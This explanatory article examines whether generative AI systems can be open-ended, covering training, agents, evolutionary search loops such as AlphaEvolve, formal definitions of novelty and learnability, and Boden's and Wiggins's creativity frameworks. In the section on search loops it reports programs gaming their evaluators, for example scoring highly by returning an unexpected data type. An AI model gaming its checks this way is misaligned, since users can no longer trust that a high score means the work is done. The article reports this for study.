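# Open-endedness in generative AI: whether models can set their own goals, judge their own output and restructure their own concepts

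## How generative models produce, score and store what they make

Generative artificial intelligence is software that is trained on large collections of human work and produces text, images, music, program code and other artifacts. An artifact here is any output that can be judged. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing artifacts that an observer finds both new and worth learning from. Researchers disagree about whether generative AI could sustain such a process without people, and much of the disagreement is about who sets the system's goal, who scores its output, and where the results end up.

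One request is enough to show how generative models produce, score and store what they make. A programmer has a C++ routine that sorts a list of numbers correctly but slowly, pastes it into a chat window and types "improve this sorting program".

### Training on human work

A generative model is a mathematical function that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before anyone uses the model, a company gathers text from web pages, books and public code, removes duplicates and junk, and fits the weights to the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from Leiden University, puts the usual scale at trillions of tokens. SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion.

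This stage, pretraining, has a single objective. At each position in the text the model receives the preceding tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights Θ to raise

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token that actually stands at position $i$ and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.9, that position costs it about 0.1. If it gave the true token 0.01, the cost is about 4.6. Whatever the model predicted, the next step starts again from the real text. Public code contains a great many sorting routines, so the weights come to encode a good deal about how people write them.

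Many image generators are instead trained to predict the noise that developers have added to pictures in measured steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit. Ventura, in *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, points out that the training objective for both kinds of model penalises departures from the training data.

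At this stage the developers chose prediction as the goal, and each predicted token was scored against human text. Only the weights remain afterwards.

### Sampling an answer

To answer the programmer, the model computes probabilities for the next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Because the draws are random, ten identical requests can return ten different sorting programs, some of them wrong.

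Because of that randomness, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If $n$ sampled programs include $m$ correct ones, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of a model's ten programs are correct, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is about 78%. How capable the model looks therefore depends on how many tries it gets and on whether anyone can pick out the correct programs.

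The request, the pasted routine and the answer so far are all in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. Text in the window can change the model's behaviour considerably. If the programmer adds two examples of slow routines alongside their faster rewrites, the answer will tend to follow the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Once the conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless other software saved the text.

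In this simple exchange, the programmer set the goal and nobody scored the output. Ventura argues more generally that a generative model is biased toward outputs that fit its training but has no separate step for inspecting the finished artifact and discarding it if it is bad.

### Training with rewards

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than following instructions, so it might plausibly respond to "improve this sorting program" with a forum poster's apology for the messy code. Developers therefore train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) classifies this further training by what judges the output. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations of good answers. In preference tuning, people typically compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score. In the third kind, a program such as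 a unit test judges the output. Anything that scores or selects artifacts is an evaluator, and a program of this kind is a verifier, an evaluator that accepts or rejects an artifact as valid.

A common method for the third kind, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, samples a group of answers to the same problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. Suppose the model writes eight sorting programs and two pass the tests. Training makes the choices in those two more probable and the choices in the other six less so. If all eight fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so the method depends on sampling at least one answer worth rewarding.

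For "make it faster" the score needs more than pass or fail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a very simple one:

$$r = \frac{\text{cost of the original program}}{\text{cost of the new program}} \quad \text{if every test passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A correct program that runs in half the time scores 2. A program that leaves two numbers out of order scores 0, however fast it is. Returning the original program unchanged safely scores 1.

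Such a score is hard to build. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding running time to the reward achieved little on its own. Existing tests finished so quickly that measurement noise could hide real differences in speed. When the researchers reran unchanged code on the machines doing the training, its rank against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They narrowed 12,275 problems to 2,723 usable ones, added more than 350,000 speed tests and timed programs on a separate cluster. A language model wrote the generators for the new test inputs, but the researchers kept only inputs on which human solutions agreed. With these changes, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote correct programs fast enough for the top half of human submissions 50.4% of the time, up from 30.7% with rewards for correctness alone.

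A well-known precedent for sorting, from before language models took over this kind of work, is DeepMind's AlphaDev. In 2023 it built short sorting routines from scratch, one machine instruction at a time, as moves in a single-player game. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) reports that AlphaDev cut the routine for three items from 18 instructions to 17 and the one for five items from 46 to 42, but only matched the best human version for four items. One saving comes from a step where the standard routine computes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already guaranteed that B is no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B is enough.

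AlphaDev's new sorting routines went into a standard C++ library. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that they made sorting up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for those above 250,000 elements. AlphaDev had no human sorting programs to imitate, but people designed the game, chose the permitted instructions and wrote the reward.

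Training with rewards changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. The programmer with the slow routine benefits from this training without having set any of its goals or scores.

### What an agent adds

The models described so far answer once and stop, whereas an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Van Duijn and colleagues define a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls and tracks the task's progress.

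Given the same request, a coding agent might open the file, time the routine on a long list and find that an inner loop takes most of the time. It might then rewrite the loop, compile the program, get an error message, correct the mistake and time the program again. Each result enters the context window as text and shapes the next step. Running code in an interpreter also makes up for a known weakness of models, which can write a correct algorithm but lose track of values when they work through the steps themselves.

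A long job can overflow the context window, and the model retains nothing from one call to the next. The harness therefore saves notes, logs and earlier attempts in files or databases, and puts selected parts back into the window when they seem useful. It may also summarize a long history. Developers can fine-tune the model on what happened, which stores the lesson in its weights, but that is usually too slow to do in the middle of a task.

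When a programmer asks a coding agent to speed up a program, the programmer sets the overall goal and the agent picks intermediate goals, such as finding the slow part first. The score depends on the program's running time and any existing tests. If there are no tests, the agent can write some, but then the same model produces both the code and part of its evaluation. When the job ends, the improved file and perhaps some notes remain, but the model's weights are unchanged.

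### The generate-score-select loop

An agent can stop at the first decent improvement. To find better ones, researchers place the model inside a search that generates many candidates, scores each one and selects some as starting points for more. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system of this kind. Its users provide a description of the problem, an initial program, and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). For the sorting request, those would be a sentence or two about speed, the slow routine, and a script that checks the output and measures the time.

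*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the pipeline that AlphaEvolve shares with its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve. Software picks a parent program from the archive, the growing store of past candidates, and sends its code to the model with the problem description and a request for improvement. The model returns an edit. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. When the archive is full, some programs must be deleted. The database in *ThetaEvolve* (2025) first ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity, so a slow but unusual sorting routine may survive because a later edit could improve it.

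The output depends heavily on the evaluator. According to *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the user's scoring code measures. That may differ from what the user wanted. If an evaluator tested sorting programs on only five fixed lists, a program that merely stored the five answers would get full marks. Bäuerle and colleagues saw real cases of this sort, including programs that got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data.

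Their study also shows how much human work accompanied the automatic search. Eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and kept revising their problem statements and scoring criteria as results came in. They often discovered what they wanted to ask only after seeing what the system did with an earlier version of the question.

The archive gives the loop a memory that the model lacks, but even when the archive holds every past program, the model can repeat old work because it has access only to the part that the harness puts in its context window. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each across four such systems. About 30% of the lines of code added during the search were exact copies of lines that the same run had deleted earlier. The winning program was typically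 only four to six edits from the starting one, and most of the remaining effort went into dead-end branches.

Newer designs give the model more control over the search. In most loops, a person sets the rule for choosing parents in advance. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets the agent direct the search, and the agent writes its own tools and runs experiments before it submits a candidate. The harness clears the agent's context from time to time, partly to help it find new ideas. An optional second agent turns past sessions into written skills, so what one session learned about sorting, for example, can help the next. These skills are stored outside the model, and its weights don't change.

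### Three capacities in question

Systems built from these parts are strong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mathematicians had yet to verify the solution when *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (Puri, 2026) reported the announcement. Two months later, *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026) reported that algorithms proposed by language models had made particle-collision calculations more efficient.

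The dispute over open-endedness is about three other capacities. The first is setting goals, which means deciding, without being asked, whether to improve a sorting program or work on something else. The second is judging output, which means telling whether a result is correct, good or interesting when nobody has supplied a test. The third is restructuring concepts. For example, someone who has always thought of sorting as comparing pairs of numbers might come to think of it as putting numbers into bins by their digits, and would then search a different set of programs.

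## What open-endedness means

The term comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated worlds of evolving creatures. They took their inspiration from biological evolution, which started from something like a single cell and has kept producing new forms for billions of years. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017), an essay meant to bring the problem to a wider audience, compares evolution to a single run of an algorithm that never seems to finish. Most evolutionary algorithms, which copy mutation and selection in software, run for a few days at best before they either settle on a solution or stop producing anything new.

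Researchers found this difference hard to measure. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", which track how long advantageous genes persist in an evolving population. A simulated world called Geb later passed the most demanding test based on these statistics, though it clearly fell far short of nature. Stanley and colleagues suspected that judging open-endedness is partly subjective. For example, a bicycle's gears look like an innovation only if there are hills that somebody wants to climb.

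The word "end" is also ambiguous. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) points out that a process may be open-ended because it never stops or because it has no specific objective. A process that never stops can still run out of new things to do, as when a system is stuck in a repeating cycle, and a process with no objective can be over in a second, like a roll of the dice. Evolution is open-ended in both senses.

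### Novelty and learnability

Recent AI research often starts from the definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind. A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, and an observer $O$ builds a statistical model of the sequence. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, $X_T$, and the loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction is.

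In one of their examples, the system is a research lab, the artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student at another lab. Then $\ell(5,20)$ is how badly a student who has read the first five papers predicts the twentieth.

The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

If the student's knowledge is frozen at any point $t$, every later paper $T$ must be followed at some point by a paper $T'$ that the student would find harder to predict. The lab can publish a long run of dull papers in between, because the condition only requires that a more surprising one eventually appears. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over any randomness in the system's output.

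The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This time, the paper $T$ stays fixed while the student reads more of the earlier ones. Each additional paper must make $T$ easier to predict. The condition covers every paper and every step, so a single paper from which the student learns nothing breaks it. Hughes and colleagues admit that this is rather strict and suggest a weaker version, in which the probability that the loss rises only has to be below some small number $\delta$.

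A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it is novel and learnable for that observer. Researchers have begun to apply this definition to their own work. For example, an appendix to *ROTATE* (2025) argues that the paper's method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates meets it.

The observer decides what counts as interesting by choosing the loss, because the formulas have no term for interestingness. For example, a student might choose a loss that measures how well they predict a paper's methods and ignores its fonts. The observer must choose the loss without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, they could ignore the system's artifacts, invent better ones and call the system open-ended.

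### Four test cases

A few simple formulas for the loss show what the two conditions let in and keep out.

| Loss $\ell(t,T)$ | Novel? | Learnable? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T-t$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $c+1/t$ | No | Yes | No |
| $T$ | Yes | No | No |
| $1-2^{-(T-t)}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A loss of $T-t$ shows the behavior that the definition is meant to capture. An observer who has seen five artifacts has a loss of 10 on the fifteenth and 95 on the hundredth, and the loss grows without limit for later artifacts. Once the observer has seen twelve, the loss on the fifteenth falls to 3.

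The loss $c+1/t$ describes a "noisy TV", a television that shows random static. It is a well-known trap for agents that seek out surprise, which can end up watching static forever. The observer gradually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, so $1/t$ shrinks toward zero and leaves only $c$, the part due to pure chance. Since $T$ does not appear in the formula, the millionth frame is no harder to predict than the next one. Static therefore isn't novel in this sense, even though no two frames are alike.

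Hughes and colleagues also consider a noisy TV that someone keeps switching to a new, arbitrary channel. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels contain no information about the next. A loss equal to $T$ is an extreme version of this, because later artifacts are always harder to predict and watching more of the earlier ones doesn't help.

The last formula shows a weakness in the definition, which cannot distinguish declining novelty from a loss that is nearing its maximum. An observer who stops watching at any point has a loss of 0.5 on the next artifact, 0.75 on the one after that and about 0.999 on the tenth. After that, the loss can rise by less than 0.001, however many artifacts follow. Both conditions still hold, because they set no minimum for how much the loss must rise. Requiring the loss to grow without limit would rule out every loss that has a maximum, such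 as the share of predictions that are wrong. It might also wrongly exclude this system, because an observer who keeps watching has a loss of 0.5 on every new artifact, so the process may be producing as much novelty as ever.

### The observer and the time horizon

A system can be open-ended for one observer but not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them. An aerospace engineering student finds them both novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien who knows all about flight would understand the designs but find nothing new in them.

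Although open-endedness depends on the observer, Hughes and colleagues argue that it can be tested once the observer is fixed, by having people study a system's past artifacts and measuring how well they predict later ones. For AI research they give priority to human observers, partly because people need to understand a system to oversee it. By this standard, a system can stop being open-ended if its artifacts become too hard for people to understand.

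Open-endedness also depends on memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order will keep finding surprising articles that earlier ones help to explain. Eventually, though, the reader starts to forget the earlier articles, and a longer reading history stops helping. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule.

Since nobody can observe a system forever, Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 physical layouts with 500,000 games. Most tasks picked at random would be too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. In one version of the training, software estimated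 how much the agent could still improve on each task and kept an archive of the highest-scoring ones. A new task replaced the lowest-scoring task in the archive if it scored higher. The tasks grew more complex as the agent improved, although the selection rule did not reward complexity.

A person watching AdA at intervals would have seen new skills appear in an understandable order. According to Hughes and colleagues, however, the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited range of tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. AdA's results fit that explanation, since bigger networks and a bigger task pool both raised its scores on unfamiliar tasks. But those experiments did not measure how well an observer could predict the agent, so the one-month figure is an informed estimate of when $\ell(t,T)$ would stop rising.

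### Models trained on fixed data

Hughes and colleagues conclude that today's foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) are not open-ended. Their argument builds on the noisy TV example. Developers typically train a foundation model on a fixed dataset. The patterns the model learned from that dataset must be learnable, so an observer who can model the same data will eventually learn them too. After that, only randomness remains unpredictable, so the loss stops rising with $T$ and the novelty condition fails.

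Suppose the programmer who wants a better sorting program sends the same request to the same model a thousand times, each time in a new conversation. Every answer is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so to someone who has read the first fifty, the fifty-first and the thousandth are on average equally hard to predict. The answers therefore fail the novelty condition, regardless of what the observer knows about the training data.

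This result applies only to the sequence of answers as a whole, so any single answer could still be a program that nobody has written before.

The original argument also covers only observers who can model the training data. No human can hold that much text in mind. Hughes and colleagues accept that a foundation model may look open-ended to people if the subject is broad enough.

They also make two concessions. First, the data isn't really fixed over a period of years, because developers periodically retrain their models on new data, some of which comes from the models' own interactions with people and the world. Second, a model's output also depends on its context, which the model could in principle use to recombine concepts in an open-ended way, provided that the results are checked against some outside measure of validity.

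The second concession describes search loops like AlphaEvolve fairly well, since they have archives and outside evaluators. Later programs in such a loop depend on earlier ones, so the argument from independent draws no longer applies. The loop is still not necessarily open-ended, because it could level off as AdA did. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places self-modifying agents and language models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones.

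Hughes and colleagues accept that some dataset might teach a model to be open-ended, but they doubt that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance. People seldom keep a neat record of how their ideas developed. What surprises an observer also depends on what that observer has already seen, so a system has to keep adapting.

### Rival definitions

Novelty and learnability are tests of a system's output, and they don't specify how to build a system that passes. In artificial life, the *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports broad agreement about the behavior that marks open-ended evolution but less about the mechanisms behind it.

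Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that they believe any evolving world must meet:

1. Individuals must satisfy some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to develop a working reproductive system.
2. New individuals must create new ways of satisfying the criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
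3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit their size or complexity.

Soros and Stanley left open whether these conditions are also sufficient. To begin testing them, they built Chromaria, a world of colored creatures. Each creature has to find a place that matches its own colors before it can reproduce. At first only the world's colorful borders offer a match, but creatures that settle become part of the scenery and give later ones more places to match. When they removed one of the four conditions, evolution stagnated. This is evidence that the condition matters in Chromaria, but it does not show that all four are necessary in every system.

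In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest property that all open-ended processes share. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. Such a process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things.

Sigaud and colleagues' definition is very easy to satisfy. Counting upward forever qualifies if the observer isn't demanding, and so does an agent that aims for speeds ever closer to its maximum. The speed example resembles the loss $1-2^{-(T-t)}$, where the novelty never ends but soon becomes negligible. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes counting, because an observer who has worked out the rule can predict every later number. Sigaud and colleagues suggest two remedies, a more demanding observer or a process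 that keeps inventing new kinds of goals instead of new goals of one kind. They also acknowledge that their definition doesn't require an agent to get better at anything.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise the same objection to novelty and learnability. An agent could go on forever producing strategies that are new and learnable but no more successful than the old ones. Their alternative is based on how much an agent needs to know in order to do well. The "bit-equivalent" of an average reward $\rho$ is the least information about the environment with which an agent can earn it:

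$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\,\ge\,\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ is the agent's action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for that action, and $\mathbb{I}$ measures how much information the action carries about those facts. An environment is open-ended if the bit-equivalent of some agent's reward can grow at least in proportion to time.

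A row of ten slot machines fails this test because identifying the best machine takes at most about 3.3 bits of information, however long the agent plays. Zhu and Van Roy's example that passes has infinitely many switches, with hidden values that average −1. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise. Only about one switch in six is worth turning on, so choosing at random gives a negative sum on average, but there are always more good switches to find.

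The environment remains open-ended even if each choice gives the agent only a 0 or a 1, with better choices making a 1 more likely. The agent can therefore keep learning forever even though its score has a maximum, as long as each further gain requires enough new information. So far the theory covers only simple problems of this type, called bandits.

In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) treat novelty and learnability as outcome metrics and argue that what matters is how a system builds its solutions. They start with a finite set $P$ of primitives, which are basic reusable elements such as comparing two things or retrieving a fact. A second set, $C$, contains ways to combine them, such as doing one after another or repeating one. The closure $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$ is everything a system can reach by repeatedly applying $C$ to $P$.

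In counting, zero and the rule "add one" generate all the natural numbers, so a tiny basis can have an infinite closure. Momennejad and Raileanu stress that an infinite closure isn't enough, because a bloated collection of special-purpose tricks can have one too. The basis should also be minimal, meaning the smallest $P$ and $C$ whose closure covers the relevant tasks. Finding such a basis is hard. Someone has to decide which tasks are relevant, and the framework doesn't yet include a method for finding the smallest basis that covers them. If Momennejad and Raileanu are right, recombining a small set of elements can be enough for open-endedness, which many critics of generative AI would dispute.

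Banzhaf and colleagues instead classify novelty by how much an observer has to change their description of the system. They call it variation if the new thing fits the observer's existing model, innovation if the model has to change, and emergence if the meta-model has to change. The meta-model is the more general set of concepts from which the observer builds models. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, draws on this work to distinguish exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness.

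Suppose an observer describes sorting programs as sequences of comparisons and swaps. A program that makes the comparisons in a new order is a variation. A program that sorts numbers into bins by their digits is an innovation, because the description has no term for bins. The same program would be a variation to an observer who already knew about bins. In biology, the step from single cells to multicellular bodies might be an example of emergence, because it adds a whole level of organization. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ does not distinguish these cases. A high loss means that an artifact surprised the observer, either because it arranged familiar parts in an unusual way or because it contained a part that the observer had no concept for.

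### Diversity, generality, continual learning and self-improvement

People sometimes use "open-ended" loosely for several related properties. One is diversity, or how much the items in a collection differ from each other. Static is about as diverse as anything can be, and a thousand pictures from an image generator may also be very diverse, but the later pictures need not be harder to predict than the earlier ones.

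Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's AlphaGo as open-ended during its training, even though it could only play Go. They regard foundation models as general but not open-ended.

In continual learning, the best agent for a problem is one that never stops learning. Sigaud and colleagues note that such an agent may still produce nothing new. For example, if a robot's floor is alternately wet and dry, and the robot forgets how to walk on one surface while it practises on the other, it will learn forever but only ever have two ways of walking. The related term "lifelong learning" usually means the ability to learn new skills without forgetting old ones.

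Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves the process by which it improves. It can do this in pursuit of a fixed target and stop when it gets there. Hughes and colleagues similarly point out that an algorithm that automatically learns how to build a general AI would not have to produce anything new after passing a Turing test, if that were its objective. Conversely, a system can be open-ended for a while without redesigning itself. AdA, for example, kept acquiring new skills for about a month with a learning algorithm that its designers had written.

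## The argument that current systems fall short

AdA's novelty eventually began to level off. Many critics of generative AI expect the same from any system that works inside a frame built by people, meaning the set of concepts, allowed solutions and criteria of success within which the system searches. Their argument depends on a distinction from research on creativity between finding something new inside a frame and changing the frame.

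### Boden's three kinds of creativity

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguishes three ways of doing this.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds out what is possible within a conceptual space, which is an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring, which it couldn't be if all organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Chemists then spent many years exploring the new space.

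Transformation gets the most attention, but Boden points out that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring. Exploration and transformation are also hard to tell apart, because any change to the rules, however trivial, permits something that wasn't possible before. Somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental.

In 2009 Boden thought that combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. A program could easily join stored concepts at random, but it lacked the knowledge of the world needed to pick out combinations that people would find apt. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from human text. Today's critics often accept that these models can combine and explore, so the dispute is now mostly about transformation.

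### Wiggins's formal version

Boden did not specify what the rules of a conceptual space consist of. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) made the idea more precise by separating three sets of rules. All three operate on a universe $U$ of possible artifacts, including unfinished ones and the blank page.

Suppose a programmer writes a small melody generator.

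- $R$ defines the conceptual space. In this case, a melody has nine notes, uses only the white piano keys from middle C to the C above, and starts and ends on middle C. With eight keys and seven free notes, there are $8^7 = 2{,}097{,}152$ such melodies.
- $T$ is the strategy for traversing the space. The generator starts on middle C and always moves to a neighboring white key. It can reach only 14 of the two million melodies this way.
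- $E$ is the set of rules for evaluation. A good melody reaches its highest note exactly once. Eight of the 14 pass.

In Wiggins's notation, double brackets turn written rules into a function that scores each item from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 means acceptance. The conceptual space is then

$$C = \{c \in U : [\![R]\!](c) \ge 0.5\}$$

and the valued artifacts that the system can produce are

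$$[\![E]\!]\big(\langle\!\langle R,T,E\rangle\!\rangle^{\diamond}(\{\top\})\big)$$

Here $\top$ is the blank page. The angle brackets stand for one step of the search, which turns a list of melodies in progress into the next list, and $\diamond$ collects everything the search can produce in any number of steps.

The separation reveals a kind of change that Boden had not distinguished. If the programmer lets the generator repeat a note as well as move to a neighbor, the generator can reach 323 melodies instead of 14, although $R$ allowed all of them from the start. Wiggins calls this change of technique a T-transformation. A student who gets better at harmonizing hymn tunes in the style of Bach makes the same kind of change. An R-transformation changes what counts as a melody. If the programmer allows the black keys, for example, the space grows to $13^7$, or about 63 million melodies.

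Transformations aren't always more important than discoveries made by exploration. An R-transformation might add a single dull melody to the space, while a lucky search might find a wonderful one already in it. Wiggins also notes that an outsider often can't tell whether exploration or transformation produced a new artifact.

Wiggins then shows that transformation is a form of search. The rules in $R$ and $T$ are sentences in some language, so a higher-level search can move through possible rule sets just as the generator moves through melodies. A new pair of rule sets succeeds if it yields something new that is valuable by the standards of the original $E$. Kekulé's ring is an example. It broke the rule about strings, but it was a good theory by the existing standard because it explained the chemical data.

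Boden objects that exploration and transformation still differ, because exploration keeps the initial rules and transformation changes some of them. The two views are compatible if we specify which rules make up the frame. The higher-level search also has a frame, since it can find only the rule sets that its language can express. If that language can name only piano keys, the generator could start using the black keys but never the pitches between keys.

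The framework covers changes in evaluation in much less detail. Wiggins left the question of how new ideas alter $E$ to future work. *Computational Creativity and Live Algorithms* (Wiggins and Forth, 2018), which applies the framework to musicians who write code on stage, also leaves this question to future work.

### Exact definitions of the three capacities

Goal setting, judgement and restructuring can be defined more exactly with Wiggins's symbols. The framework has no symbol for a goal, so the definition of goal setting extends it slightly.

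- **Setting goals** means choosing the $R$ and $E$ with which a search begins. The programmer decided that the generator would write nine-note tunes with one high point. A generator with this capacity might decide to work on rhythms instead.
- **Judging output** means applying $E$ and, in a stronger sense, revising it. A few lines of code can check for a single highest note. Revising $E$ would mean, for example, concluding from experience that this rule rejects too many good tunes.
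- **Restructuring concepts** means changing $R$ or extending the language in which $R$ is written. Admitting the black keys changes $R$. Introducing the idea of a motif, a short pattern that later tunes can reuse as a unit, adds a new primitive to the language.

### The argument in three premises

Versions of the argument differ, but most fit this outline:

1. Current generative systems recombine elements that they learned from a fixed human record.
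2. Lasting open-endedness needs new goals, new criteria and new primitives.
3. In current systems, these come from outside.

Therefore, current systems are not open-ended on their own.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. The claim about recombination is meant to support premise 3, but it does so only for primitives. If a system can only rearrange what it has learned, any new primitive has to come from elsewhere. But recombination has little to do with who chose the goal or wrote the criteria. Even if AlphaEvolve's underlying model could invent new concepts, users would still have to write the evaluation function.

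### Cao and Yang's ladder

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives one of the fullest versions of this argument. Cao and Yang observe that current systems usually work within a frame supplied in advance. A benchmark comes with a task, a permitted form of answer and a standard of success, and a theorem prover comes with a formal language and a checker. They see two gaps between such systems and open-ended ones. The "vocabulary gap" is the difficulty of inventing and keeping new primitives, and the "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging a primitive whose value may only appear later.

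They rank systems on a ladder of innovation autonomy:

| Level | How the system searches | Source of concepts and criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Answers directly, with no improvement loop | People supply both | Standard chat assistants, basic tool-using agents |
| L1 | Generates, tests and improves candidates in a fixed space | People supply both | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, coding agents with unit tests, theorem provers with checkers |
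| L2 | Also searches over abstractions, hypotheses or research plans | The system adds some concepts, and people supply the criteria | DreamCoder, Stitch, The AI Scientist, autonomous lab agents |
| L3 | Changes the frame itself | The system creates and revises both | None |

FunSearch, like AlphaEvolve, evolves programs against an automatic evaluator. DreamCoder solves programming tasks and turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions, and Stitch extracts such functions from existing collections of programs. The AI Scientist generates research ideas, tests them and drafts papers.

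The ladder ranks systems by how much of the frame they supply, so a problem's difficulty doesn't affect a system's level. Navier–Stokes is extremely hard, but mathematicians posed it long before OpenAI's agents began working on it. Cao and Yang also argue that bigger models, more data and longer context windows improve search within a frame without necessarily bringing a system closer to L3.

These placements are judgements, and Cao and Yang describe their framework as primarily diagnostic and conceptual. L2 is a rather mixed group. DreamCoder extends the language it writes its next programs in, whereas The AI Scientist may explore many hypotheses without adding any primitives. The ladder also has no level for a system that revises its criteria while its concepts stay fixed. Cao and Yang come close to an example with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-modifying system whose verifier evolves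 along with its solver. They also plot systems on two axes, one for vocabulary and one for verifiers, which suits such cases better than a single ranking.

### The claim that agents can't transform a space

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) apply Boden's categories and conclude that agents built on language models can be creative by combination and exploration, but not yet by transformation.

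Interpolation means searching between known examples, extrapolation means searching beyond them, and "hyperpolation" means leaving the dimensions in which all the examples lie. A generator trained only on single-line melodies would be extrapolating if it wrote a longer or higher melody than any it had encountered, and hyperpolating if it wrote two voices sounding at once.

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that an agent tends to stay within the existing understanding of a subject because it picks each action by sampling from a statistical model of human language. Some agents can write new tools for themselves, which could in theory change the space of possible actions. But the same language model writes the tools, so the researchers expect them to fill gaps in that space rather than transform it. They consider even GPT-5.2's new formula in theoretical physics closer to extrapolation than to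 hyperpolation. The model found it by simplifying a series of expressions, spotting a pattern and proposing a general rule.

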